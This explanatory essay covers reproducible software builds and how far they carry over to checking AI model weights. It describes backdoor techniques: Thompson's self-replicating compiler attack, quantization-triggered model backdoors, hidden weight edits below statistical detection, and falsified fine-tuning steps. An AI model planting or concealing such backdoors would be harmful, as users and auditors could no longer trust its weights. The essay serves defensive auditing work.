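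A packager who can't fix a package can ask the release team for an exception and explain why. Debian's public list of these decisions (Debian, 2026) includes a standing exception for the Linux kernel, dating from June. The team has also let through particular versions of the compiler GCC, the web platform Node.js, the file-sharing program Samba, and ggml, the library that llama.cpp uses to run AI models. Some exceptions were made only because results were late, so the list overstates the number of packages that can't be reproduced.

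Other exceptions reflect a conflict between making programs faster and letting users check them. With profile-guided optimisation, a developer compiles a program, runs it to measure which parts it uses most, and compiles it again to make those parts faster. The measurements can vary, so a rebuilt program may not match the published copy. In October the release team exempted a version of rust-coreutils, a set of basic commands, and said the conflict needed broader discussion.

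The percentages can therefore be misleading as a measure of security. A computer on which 97% of packages are reproducible may still run a kernel that nobody has reproduced, and the kernel controls everything else. The rule probably helps most by stopping the number of unexplained packages from growing, which gives volunteers a realistic chance of dealing with the existing ones.

### Who does the rebuilding

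A rebuild by Debian itself would be weak evidence if an attacker controlled Debian's systems. Levsen, who helps run the main rebuilding service, asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him, and urged them to set up their own services. By May 2026 there were five or six such services for Debian.

Users can also require several rebuilders to agree. In November 2025 kpcyrd released repro-threshold, an add-on for apt that installs a package only if enough rebuilders have confirmed it, as Reproducible Builds (2025) reported. Suppose a user chooses five rebuilders and requires three confirmations. An attacker who had taken over Debian's build server would also need to control at least three of the five. The user would have to do without packages that lack enough confirmations, such as the kernel, or make exceptions for them.

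NixOS, another Linux distribution, is designed to make rebuilding easier. Each package definition specifies the source, the tools needed to build it and the tools used to build those, so it already describes most of the build environment. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), researchers have found more than 90% of over 80,000 packages in the Nix collection to be reproducible. This rate isn't directly comparable with Debian's because the collections and tests differ. In November 2025, NixOS also began collecting signed hashes from independent builders so that users could eventually compare them before installing a program.

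### How F-Droid ships a developer's own signature

F-Droid is an app store for open-source Android apps. Like Debian, it compiles programs itself, and it traditionally signed the results with its own keys. This protected users from a developer who published clean source code but distributed a malicious app. But users had to trust F-Droid not to add anything. They also couldn't easily switch between F-Droid's version and the developer's, because Android accepts an update only if it has the same signer as the installed app.

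Reproducible builds solve both problems. F-Droid's *Reproducible Builds* describes the procedure:

1. F-Droid compiles the app from its public source, without signing it.
2. It downloads the developer's signed copy.
3. It copies the developer's signature onto its own build.
4. It checks whether the signature is valid there. Android's newer signatures cover every byte of the app except the signature itself, so this works only if the two builds are identical.
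5. If they match, it publishes the app with the developer's signature. If not, it doesn't publish that version.

This is the clearest case in software of a repackager proving that it added nothing. A user who distrusts F-Droid can check the developer's signature, which would be invalid if F-Droid had changed a single byte. F-Droid's rebuild gives the user evidence that the developer's file came from the public source. The user still has to trust that F-Droid did the rebuild, unless they or someone else repeats it. F-Droid's *Making reproducible builds visible* (2025) likewise argues that a badge displayed by an app store would be only a promise that somebody ran the check.

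The comparison is strict, and some apps fail it. When F-Droid put the developer's signature on its own build of version 43 of Aurora Store, the check failed because the contents did not match. A developer then has to find the cause, which might be a different version of Java, an image compressor that gives inconsistent results, or Windows line endings. F-Droid (2023) acknowledged that few apps had used the method until then, but the share of new versions that are reproducible has risen steadily.

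The best time to do the check is soon after release. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible between 2018 and 2026. They could still compile 83% of them, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, so about 78% passed overall. Most of the failures to compile happened because a component the app needed was no longer available, so people could no longer check those apps even though the apps had not changed.

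### Signal and Google Play

Checking the published copy has been harder for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, because most of its Android users get it from Google Play. Signal publishes instructions for compiling the app and comparing the result with the copy on a phone. In 2025 the comparison stopped working. Greyson Parrelli, a Signal developer, explained that Google Play had started adding information about languages and resources to some of the app's files after Signal uploaded it.

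Signal's comparison script already skipped a few files that were expected to differ, such as those containing signatures. It couldn't safely skip the newly altered files, because they also contained parts of the app that needed checking. Parrelli was reluctant to make the script examine them in detail, since this would complicate a program that users could easily read, but he saw no other reasonable option.

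Signal later changed its script for comparing apps in *Update reproducible build script to handle acceptable resource differences*. The script now ignores what Signal describes in its instructions as harmless information added by the Play Store, and still reports that the apps match. The change added 1,736 lines across eight files, not all of them in the script itself. Signal also removed a sentence from its instructions that had described the script as "short and easy to examine".

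That report may well be correct, but it's weaker evidence than a match on F-Droid, because the user has to trust Signal's judgment about which differences are harmless. In 2019 a Tor Browser developer, boklm, had already criticised Signal's script, in *Android bundles based on ESR 68 are not built reproducibly anymore*, for ignoring a troublesome file instead of fixing the difference. Stegerman (2022), in *On android "secure messengers" and reproducible builds (or lack thereof)*, concluded that several messaging apps' builds might be reproducible but that their scripts didn't allow users to verify it.

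Google changed the files after Signal built its app, so Signal could not have prevented the problem by building more carefully. Google offers developers a separate signed record of an app's compiled code, but F-Droid points out that this record is optional, leaves out other important files and requires users to check it by hand. A store that alters the apps it distributes would need to publish its changes precisely enough for others to repeat them.

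### Thompson's compiler attack

All these checks assume that the compiler does what its source code specifies. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) shows why this assumption is a problem. He starts from the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing compiler to turn the new one's source code into a program.

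A compiler can contain information that has disappeared from its source. Thompson's example is the vertical tab, a character that computers store as the number 11. He wanted programmers to be able to type `\v` for it. The old compiler didn't recognise `\v`, so he first wrote the number 11 in the new compiler's source and compiled it. Once the new compiler was installed, he could replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the compiler now turned `\v` into 11. The number was no longer in the source, but every later version of the compiler would get it from the one before.

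Thompson used the same trick to hide a backdoor:

1. He added code that made the compiler recognise the source of the Unix login program and compile it so that it also accepted a password of his choice.
2. He added more code that made it recognise the compiler's own source and insert both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this altered source and installed the result as the official compiler.
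4. He deleted both additions from the source.

Anyone who later compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another compiler with the backdoor. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler would not have revealed the backdoor. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves.

Thompson did carry out the attack inside Bell Labs, where he worked. According to the notes in thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, colleagues noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the backdoor. A careful attacker would have avoided that mistake. Independent rebuilders might not catch such an attack. If Debian and five volunteers all use the same infected compiler, they will produce the same infected program and their hashes will match.

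### Checking a compiler with another compiler

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling, which he describes in full in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Suppose someone suspects that their copy of GCC, the compiler most Linux distributions use, has been tampered with. They have its source code and a second compiler from a different group, such as Intel.

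1. They compile GCC's source with the suspect GCC. This should produce an exact copy of the suspect. If it doesn't, they have to find out why before going on.
2. They compile the same source with Intel's compiler. This gives them a second GCC, whose machine instructions differ from the suspect's because Intel's compiler makes different choices.
3. They use the second GCC to compile GCC's source again, which gives them a third GCC.
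4. They compare the third GCC with the suspect, bit for bit.

The test works because what a program does should depend on its source, not on which compiler built it. Two copies of a calculator from different compilers may contain different instructions, but both should give 4 for 2 + 2. In the same way, the suspect and the second GCC should turn GCC's source into the same file. If the suspect has a backdoor like Thompson's, it adds that backdoor to its output. The second GCC has no such backdoor, so the files differ.

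The test still works if Intel's compiler has a backdoor of its own, as long as that backdoor doesn't recognise GCC's source and insert the same hidden code. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and a cautious user can repeat the test with a third or fourth compiler. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method, and Wheeler's slides list demonstrations on GCC, a small C compiler named Tiny C and a Lisp compiler.

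This largely answers Thompson's claim that no amount of checking source code can protect people. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, so checking that source becomes useful. But few people do the test. F-Droid calls it the gold standard and says it is difficult to achieve. It also requires a compiler that builds reproducibly, which is a problem for Debian because its GCC packages use profile-guided optimisation. Someone could test a GCC compiled without that step, but that would not be the file Debian distributes.

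### Building a compiler from a tiny program

Another approach, called bootstrapping, is to build a compiler without using any existing one. Fisher (2018), in *Bootstrapping a C compiler*, explains it with an imaginary project that starts from a small handwritten program. The program only converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes, so typing `48 69` produces a file containing those two bytes. A person can then write a slightly more capable program in hexadecimal, use it to build a simple assembler, and continue until they have a C compiler.

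Volunteers have done this with GNU Guix, a Linux distribution that since 2023 has been able to build its software starting from a 357-byte program, small enough for an expert to check by hand, instruction by instruction. That program builds a series of simple tools, which lead to a small compiler called GNU Mes, then to Tiny C, then to an old version of GCC, and finally to a modern one. People can read the source at every stage.

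However, Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, who develops GNU Mes, notes that the route still goes through GCC 2.95.3, from 2001, because newer versions need a more capable compiler to build them. In 2026, Laurent Huberdeau offered a shorter start with pnut, a C compiler that can run in an ordinary Unix command shell. Users can begin with any of several independent shells, so an attacker would have to corrupt the particular one they chose.

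Bootstrapping leaves some things unchecked. Guix still needs a working kernel and a few ready-made programs to run the process, and any bootstrap needs a processor. Thompson warned that a backdoor in a processor's microcode, the instructions built into the chip, would be almost impossible to detect. Running the bootstrap on very different machines and comparing the results helps in the same way as using different compilers.

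### Malicious source reproduces perfectly

Even a fully bootstrapped, reproducible program can be harmful. Levsen tells audiences that building insecure software reproducibly does not make it secure. Debian's faulty OpenSSL patch was in the public source package, so every independent rebuild would have matched the published copy.

Part of the xz backdoor was in the release archive but not in the repository. Debian's rebuilders would have started from that archive and probably reported a match. In a 2025 paper on NixOS, Julien Malka argues that reproducible builds could still have helped, because someone can build the program from both the archive and the repository and investigate any difference. That test would not detect a backdoor placed entirely in the repository, which somebody would have to find by reading the code or watching the program run.

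## Recreating a model's weights

A volunteer rebuilds a program from its source code. It's less obvious what someone should rebuild a model from, because nobody writes weights by hand. The answer determines what a publisher has to release before others can check the weights.

### What counts as a model's source

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published one for AI. It requires publishers to release the form of a model that people would want to have when modifying it, and it lists three parts:

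1. The weights.
2. The complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it.
3. Information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

The publisher must describe all the data, including any it can't share, and list where to get the rest, even if people have to pay for it. It doesn't have to release the data.

A model can therefore meet the definition even though nobody outside the organization that trained it can recreate its weights. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and publishes a careful description of the records. Another hospital could use the description to train a similar model on its own records. The two models might give much the same answers, but their weights would differ throughout, so comparing the weights could not reveal whether someone had tampered with the first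 model. Hatta (2026) makes this objection in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* and reports a similar one from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software.

The Open Source Initiative's defence is that training data isn't equivalent to source code. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* states that researchers don't necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model. That is true of fine-tuning, which starts from the finished weights. But people also use source code to check whether a program is what its publisher claims, and a description of the data isn't enough to check a model this way.

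Debian has debated the same question. Debian developer Mo Zhou calls a model with an open licence but hidden training data "ToxicCandy". On a Debian mailing list, another member agreed that models with secret training data don't belong in Debian's main archive, which accepts only free software (*Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, 2024). In April 2025 Zhou proposed a vote to exclude such models from that archive, and eight other members backed the proposal (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2025). According to the proposal's own appendix, almost no useful model would qualify for the archive.

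In the debate, one member pointed out that a programmer stranded on a desert island would be better off with a model they could modify than without one, and that they would need the original data only to recreate it. Someone replied on the Debian mailing list (2025) that people are also better off with a useful proprietary program than with nothing, yet Debian still keeps such programs out of its main archive. Another contributor to the Debian mailing list (2025) was more concerned about biases and backdoors. If the training data is public, people may be able to find the data responsible and, at least for a small model, retrain it without that data.

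Practical problems made the decision harder. A llama.cpp packager wrote on the Debian mailing list, in *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (2025), that rebuilding even a fairly trivial model would take dozens of hours on a graphics processor. Someone else on the Debian mailing list (2025) suggested that a package could include optional instructions for downloading the data and retraining the model, so that Debian would not have to store 100-terabyte files for decades. Debian already distributes a backgammon program, gnubg, whose neural network weights come without source in this sense. In Pappacoda's talk *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet* (2025), gnubg's former maintainer admits that he had not given this much thought.

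Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, saying the community wasn't ready to vote (Debian mailing list, *withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025). Debian's later vote on AI was about contributions that people write with AI (Help Net Security, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*).

The two sides seem to want the source for different purposes. Someone can usually change a model starting from its weights, but needs the exact data, code and settings to check how those weights were produced. The highest class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades models by how much their developers publish, calls for raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs. But Hatta notes that even a model in that class may come out differently when someone trains it again.

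### Why the same training gives different weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after nearly every calculation. This makes the order of additions matter. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. The next number below it in that format is 65,472, and nothing in between is available. Suppose a program adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

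- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, −65,504 + 1 should be −65,503. The format has no such number, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

Results from real processors differ in the same way. Badash and colleagues ran the same short calculation on two NVIDIA graphics processors. The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0.

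Training a model involves an enormous number of such sums, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A difference in the last digit of one weight therefore affects every later step, and after thousands of steps the weights from two runs can be quite different.

The order of the sums can depend on the hardware. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units, and different processors split it differently. In a large run, each machine computes adjustments to the weights from its own share of the training examples, and the machines then add these adjustments together over a network. A cluster of six machines may add them in a different order from a cluster of four. The number of processors can also change the order in which the model sees the examples, because the software divides the examples among them.

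For these reasons, Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that training is inherently non-reproducible. Hatta considers exact repetition a difficult but manageable engineering problem, and cites researchers who exactly reproduced seven models in 2022, one of them commercial. PyTorch, the most popular software for training models, has settings that can make a run repeatable on the same kind of machine with the same software. Even with these settings, a run generally doesn't give the same result on a different kind of processor.

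### Rebuilding a quantized copy

Quantizing a model is the easiest of these processes to repeat. It needs no training data, and llama.cpp does it on an ordinary processor. An independent rebuild could show users whether a quantized copy is faithful to the original, which the original developer's signature can't.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no model weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They asked whether each publisher had recorded everything someone else would need to rebuild one of its files exactly: the full-precision weights, any calibration file, the version of the quantizing program and the environment it was compiled in.

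None of the 198 repositories had recorded the full environment used to make its files. This partly reflects the GGUF format, which has no field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its own. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen named the release of llama.cpp that the publisher had used, but none named the compiler or the type of processor. The more valuable inputs were often available. An outsider could get both the original weights and any calibration file for up to 148 of the repositories.

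To find out how much the missing information mattered, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files that bartowski had published, a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models. When they used only the information in the model cards, one of the eight matched. When they supplied two more settings, seven matched on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers.

One of these settings was the recipe. Publishers often keep a model's more sensitive parts at higher precision, even when a label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests that all the weights are 4-bit. In three of the models, bartowski had departed from the standard recipe for that label by leaving some parts at 32 bits and storing others at 5, 6 or 8 bits. Liu and Tsai could not rebuild any of the smallest model's 23 quantized versions from the label alone, but they could rebuild all 23 once they had the recipe.

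The finished file lists the precision of each part, so a person checking it can copy the recipe from there. This means taking one input from the file being checked, but the recipe can only specify standard formats, which limits what a dishonest publisher could do with it.

The other setting controls how the quantizing program rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some processors can do both operations at once and round only at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Rounding this to 1.02 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0001.

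That tiny difference can change a quantized file because the program tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, the rounding determines which one the program keeps, and a different scale can change the codes for the weights in that block. llama.cpp combined the two operations by default on the ARM processors in recent Apple computers, but not on ordinary x86 machines. With the combination turned off, both types of processor gave the same results for all four formats that Liu and Tsai tested with a recent release.

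It barely reduced quality. In a test on one model, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts text rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. In July 2026, a developer proposed making this the default in llama.cpp, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

The eighth file came from an older release that compiled differently depending on the processor of the machine used. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and settings, and none produced a matching file. On ARM, two of the 8-bit files also failed to match, but only in blocks where every weight was zero. The two types of processor had stored zero with different codes, so the models were still identical.

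This study compared the weights rather than the whole files because the quantizing program also records the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer. This is similar to the build paths that cause trouble for Debian's volunteers, and software could remove it in the same way. The rounding problem is harder because it affects the weights themselves, and nobody can remove it afterwards.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. To decide which weights it most needs to preserve, a publisher can run the original model on sample text and record in this file which ones have the most influence. Liu and Tsai repeated this for one model, using the same text and the same release of llama.cpp as the publisher. The new file had the right structure, but none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the published ones. A typical value was off by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141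 of the quantized model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights). A person checking a quantized copy therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file and its hash.

Cesarano and Monperrus count quantization among the repeatable steps that people could check with ordinary hashes. The trial supports this, but only if the publisher also records the environment and shares the calibration file. That would add a few lines to the model card and one file to the upload. The free tool ggufpacker already packages the inputs so that others can repeat the conversion.

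Without these details, users could accept a copy that nearly matches their own rebuild, but this leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai measured how much untampered copies made on different machines vary, then tried to hide changes within that range. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, they could make about two million small changes in random places without the copy standing out. They also made a targeted change, slightly altering the numbers that represent a single word so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks detected this, though an exact comparison would have.

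Even an exact match verifies only the step from the original to the quantized copy. If the original has a backdoor, an honest conversion will normally keep it, and everyone who repeats the conversion will get the same hash. Attackers can also prepare an original that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization, as researchers showed for GGUF in 2025. A rebuild would confirm only that the person who quantized such a model did so honestly.

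### Replaying parts of a fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning costs more to repeat because it involves training. Companies without suitable processors often pay a provider to do it. The provider could skip some of the work, start from a cheaper model or add a backdoor, and then send the customer a convincing set of records. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed a way to check the provider's work without repeating all of it:

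1. Before training, the customer and the provider agree on the base model, data and settings, and record their hashes.
2. After each step, the provider records hashes of the training data used in that step and of the model's new state, along with figures such as how much the weights changed. Every few steps it also saves a full checkpoint.
3. When training ends, the provider gives the auditor a final hash that depends on all these records, so it can't quietly change them later.
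4. The auditor then chooses some steps at random.
5. For each one, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step and checks that the results match exactly.

A checkpoint for this purpose has to include the weights, the running averages of earlier adjustments that affect the next one, and the training program's place in the data and in the sequence of random numbers. The auditor has to choose which steps to check after the provider has committed to the checkpoints, because a provider who knew the choice in advance could do only those steps honestly.

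Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps of adapter training on three models with about 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. They also tested whether an audit would catch cheating. In a 100-step run on the 7-billion-weight model, they falsified one figure at step 19 and another at step 35, and skipped an update at step 51. The auditor's program drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the weights were recorded as unchanged. The audit took about two and a half minutes, and the training took six. In tests on a smaller model, all 29 audits of an honest run accepted it, and all nine audits of altered runs rejected them.

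Those results show that replay can recognise a bad step when it reaches one. Whether it reaches one depends on chance. If a run has *N* steps, *k* of them bad, and the auditor checks *s* different steps at random, the probability of choosing at least one bad step is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all the checks land on good steps. Suppose the auditor checks 10 steps out of 200. With a single bad step, the chance of finding it is 10/200, or 5%. With ten bad steps, the first check misses with probability 190/200, the next with probability 189/199, and so on down to 181/191. Multiplying all ten gives a 59% chance of missing every bad step, and so a 41% chance of finding at least one.

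| Bad steps out of 200 | Chance of finding one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 180 |
| 5 | 23% | 74 |
| 10 | 41% | 41 |

Real audits do somewhat better than this because the auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random checks would cover at least one bad step 55% of the time in a run of 200 steps with five bad steps and a checkpoint every five steps.

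Random checks are good at catching a provider who skips a lot of work to save money, because that produces many bad steps. They are much weaker against an attacker who needs only a few bad steps. The auditor can check nearly every step, but repeating the whole run might then be simpler.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by using the provider's reported figures to identify unusual-looking steps and check them more often. When the provider had increased the size of the adjustments at some steps, this cut the median audit time by 49% in one case and 67% in another. But skipped updates didn't look unusual, and audits that targeted suspicious steps took 38% longer to find them than random audits with the same chance of success. The comparison also relied on knowing where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A clever attacker could also make the reported figures look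 ordinary.

An older method, proof-of-learning (2021), also saved checkpoints and repeated selected parts of the training. It accepted small numerical differences, and researchers later found ways to exploit this tolerance. ReplayAudit requires an exact match, so the auditor needs the same type of graphics processor and the same software as the provider. Making the calculations repeatable also slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text, but had no noticeable effect on the finished models' accuracy.

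This approach could also help people who download fine-tunes, but only if the makers keep the records during training and publish their data and checkpoints. A maker who has kept no records can't create them later without training the model again. With such records, users of Reflection 70B could have used the agreed hash of the base model to check whether it was Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, instead of having to work this out from the weights.

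### Checking a calculation on another kind of processor

An auditor who needs the same processor as the trainer may have to rent one, possibly from the company under investigation. Badash and colleagues solved part of this problem with Hawkeye, a system that exactly reproduces an NVIDIA graphics processor's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplications make up most of the computation in training a model.

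NVIDIA doesn't publish all the details of how its chips add numbers, so researchers worked them out by experiment. They gave the chip sums in which very large numbers cancelled out and very small numbers did not. If a small number was missing from the answer, the chip must have added it to a large one before the large ones cancelled. By trying many arrangements, the researchers recovered the order of the additions, and similar tests showed how the chip rounds. They then wrote a program that follows the same rules. Its results matched those of three generations of NVIDIA chips, including on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

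Hawkeye doesn't require the trainer to slow anything down. To match the trainer's multiplications, the auditor only needs to know which chip the trainer used. To repeat a whole training run, the auditor must also reproduce the other operations, the order of the data and the way the machines combined their results.

The company Gensyn took a different approach with Verde, introduced in 2025. Verde settles disputes using RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that Gensyn wrote to give exactly the same results on different kinds of processor. A customer gives the same job to two providers, and if they return different weights, a referee looks for the first step at which their records disagree. The referee can check the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on, which takes about 17 comparisons for a run of 80,000 steps. The referee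 then finds the first calculation that differs within the disputed step and repeats only that calculation. This works as long as at least one provider is honest, but training is slower for both.

### A full training run that others can check

Gensyn also used RepOps to train a complete language model, Open-1B. According to Gensyn's report, *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, September 2026), anyone can repeat any step of the main training on their own computer and compare the result with a published hash. The model has 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using 48 NVIDIA H100 processors for about a month. It published the data, the code, the hashes and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

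To make this possible, Gensyn had to deal with each thing that normally makes training runs diverge.

| What usually varies | What Gensyn did |
|---|---|
| The order in which a processor adds numbers | RepOps uses the same order on every processor |
| Whether *a* × *b* + *c* rounds once or twice | RepOps always rounds twice |
| Extremely small numbers, which Apple's graphics processors treat as zero | RepOps treats them as zero on every processor |
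| Random numbers | RepOps calculates each one from a starting value and its position in the sequence |
| The order of the training examples | The order stays the same however many machines take part |
| The order in which machines combine their adjustments | The machines follow a fixed order that one computer can imitate |

The last two rows let one person check the work of a whole cluster. The auditor can use a PC or an Apple computer, which calculates the adjustments for each of the 48 processors in turn, adds them up in the order the cluster used and updates the weights.

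Gensyn got some early evidence that this works when engineering failures interrupted the run several times. After each failure, it went back to an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps, and used their hashes to confirm that the restart had worked. The published tools allow a stronger test, in which a stranger checks for a match on a computer with a different processor.

No single volunteer could check the whole run, because the training took 27.8 days on 48 processors and would take a single H100 more than three and a half years. Gensyn hopes that many people will each check a few of the 80,957 steps. They would cover more of the run by dividing the steps among themselves than by choosing at random. After 10,000 random checks, any particular step would have only about a 12% chance of having been checked. Donaghy and colleagues argue that complete coverage matters because an attacker may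 need only a few examples to plant a backdoor.

Open-1B shows that a developer can train a language model so that other people can reproduce every step, bit for bit. This disproves the claim by Cesarano and Monperrus as a general statement about training. The claim is still a good description of almost every model people download today, because the developers used ordinary software and didn't record what an auditor would need. Gensyn's method can't make those models reproducible, since it has to be in place when training starts.

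It is also slow. An ordinary PyTorch version of the same model trained 5.2 times as fast on the full cluster and 6.8 times as fast on a single machine with eight processors. These figures exclude the time spent computing hashes. With hashing at every step, as in the actual run, the difference on the full cluster grows to about 6.7 times. Gensyn expects to remove most of that extra time by computing the hashes on the graphics processors.

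Gensyn limited the slowdown by using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. With the more usual 16-bit numbers, its software was about 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. But the lower precision seems to have made the model worse at predicting text. When Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design with ordinary 16-bit software on the same data in the same order, the two versions' performance gradually diverged.

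Open-1B is weaker than a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI also published their data and code. On ten standard tests, Open-1B averaged 50.1 and OLMo 61.5. OLMo was trained on ten times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reproducible training. But the slowdown was one reason Gensyn used less text, and anyone else with a fixed budget would also have to choose between reproducible training and more text.

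Making training reproducible is probably too expensive for the largest models for now. A company that expects to train a model for three months would have to wait more than a year or find several times as many processors. Hatta thinks it makes little sense to demand full reproducibility of models with a trillion weights at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models for particular fields. Fine-tunes are probably a better place to start than base models. They take far fewer training steps, and ReplayAudit's overhead was much smaller than Gensyn's because it doesn't try to produce the same results on different kinds of processor.

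Gensyn has a commercial interest in these results. It is building a network in which people pay strangers to train models on the strangers' computers, and customers will want a way to check that the work was done. This isn't a reason to dismiss Open-1B, since Gensyn has published what people need to test its claims. But the auditors depend on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary.

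That dependence resembles the problem Thompson described with compilers. If RepOps had a fault or a hidden function that altered the weights, every auditor who used it would get the same altered weights and report a match. A second library, written independently with the same ordering and rounding rules, would be a useful check, like the second compiler in Wheeler's test. An auditor could also use the second library to confirm individual operations without repeating a whole step.

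### Harmful data that the developer declared

An exact replay confirms that a developer used the data it published, but that data may still be harmful. ReplayAudit leaves this case out of scope, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases from a model. If an attacker had put a few malicious pages on the web before Open-1B's data was collected, those pages would be in the published dataset, and every auditor would train on them and still get the right hash.

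Publishing the data lets people look for such pages, but there is far too much of it to read. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents. A person who spent one second on each, without breaks, would need more than ten years to look at them all. Software can search for known problems, such as copies of a particular image, but it can't reliably recognise a harmful example that nobody has thought to look for.

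Stable Diffusion's developers were open about using LAION-5B, and the dataset had been public for more than a year before the Stanford Internet Observatory identified the abuse images in it. Throughout that time, a perfect replay of the training would have produced matching weights despite the abuse images. But it would also have established exactly which images the model was trained on, and someone with enough computing power could then have removed the illegal ones and retrained the model.

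## Reading what a derivative changed

Few people will repeat a model's training, but many can download both a fine-tune and the model it came from. Programmers review a patched program by comparing it with the original and reading only what differs. A computer can compare two models' weights just as easily, but the differences are much harder to understand.

### Reading a Debian patch

Debian normally distributes a package's source as two archives, one with the files that upstream released and one with a `debian` folder containing the build instructions and Debian's patches. A signed text file lists the hashes of both. A reviewer can check that the upstream archive matches the copy on upstream's website and then read only Debian's archive. Packagers sometimes have to rebuild the upstream archive, for example to remove files that Debian can't legally distribute, and then the reviewer has to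 compare its contents with upstream's instead.

Here is an invented patch to a program that creates accounts:

```
Description: Let people aged 16 and 17 create accounts
--- a/signup.c
+++ b/signup.c
@@ -40,3 +40,3 @@
 int may_register(int age) {
-    return age >= 18;
+    return age >= 16;
 }
```

The line with a minus sign is upstream's, and the line with a plus sign replaces it. Anyone who knows a little programming can work out, without running the program or trying every age, that the function now gives a different answer only for ages 16 and 17. They can also see that the description is accurate and, if this is Debian's only patch, that the rest of upstream's code is unchanged.

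A reviewer would still have to check whether another part of the program assumes that every user is an adult. Debian's OpenSSL patch was also short, and the people who discussed it misjudged its effect. Reading Debian's patches would not have exposed the xz backdoor either, because it was in the upstream archive.

Many changes also go unread. In 2022 Nasif Imtiaz and Laurie Williams of North Carolina State University studied the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, including npm and PyPI. They looked for evidence that someone other than the author had reviewed each change. They found that 52.5% of the updates had been only partly reviewed, and that only 9% of the packages had every update in the study fully reviewed. One in five updates contained a file that the researchers couldn't trace to the project's public repository, sometimes for a harmless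 reason, such as the file being generated automatically.

Reviewers miss things even when they read the code. In a 2013 experiment by Anne Edmundson and colleagues, 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. But a user worried about a particular patch can at least read it, or pay someone else to.

### Subtracting one set of weights from another

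To make the same comparison for a fine-tune, a program subtracts each of the base model's weights from the matching weight in the fine-tune. The same subtraction is used to move a fine-tune to a new base. Some results are easy to interpret. If every difference is zero, the fine-tune is a copy of the base model under another name. If only certain matrices differ, the maker left the others unchanged, which may confirm or contradict their description of the training.

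The maker of an adapter has already published the difference as two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is the exact change. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, they hold 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

As the model processes a word, each row of *A* measures how closely the layer's input matches a certain pattern, and the adapter adds the corresponding column of *B* in proportion to the match. The adapter therefore works like 16 rules of the form "add more of that the more the input looks like this". But each "this" and "that" is a list of 4,096 unlabelled numbers, and later layers transform the result before it affects the model's answer. At rank 16, an adapter that changes all 252 main matrices in Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, has 4,032 such rules.

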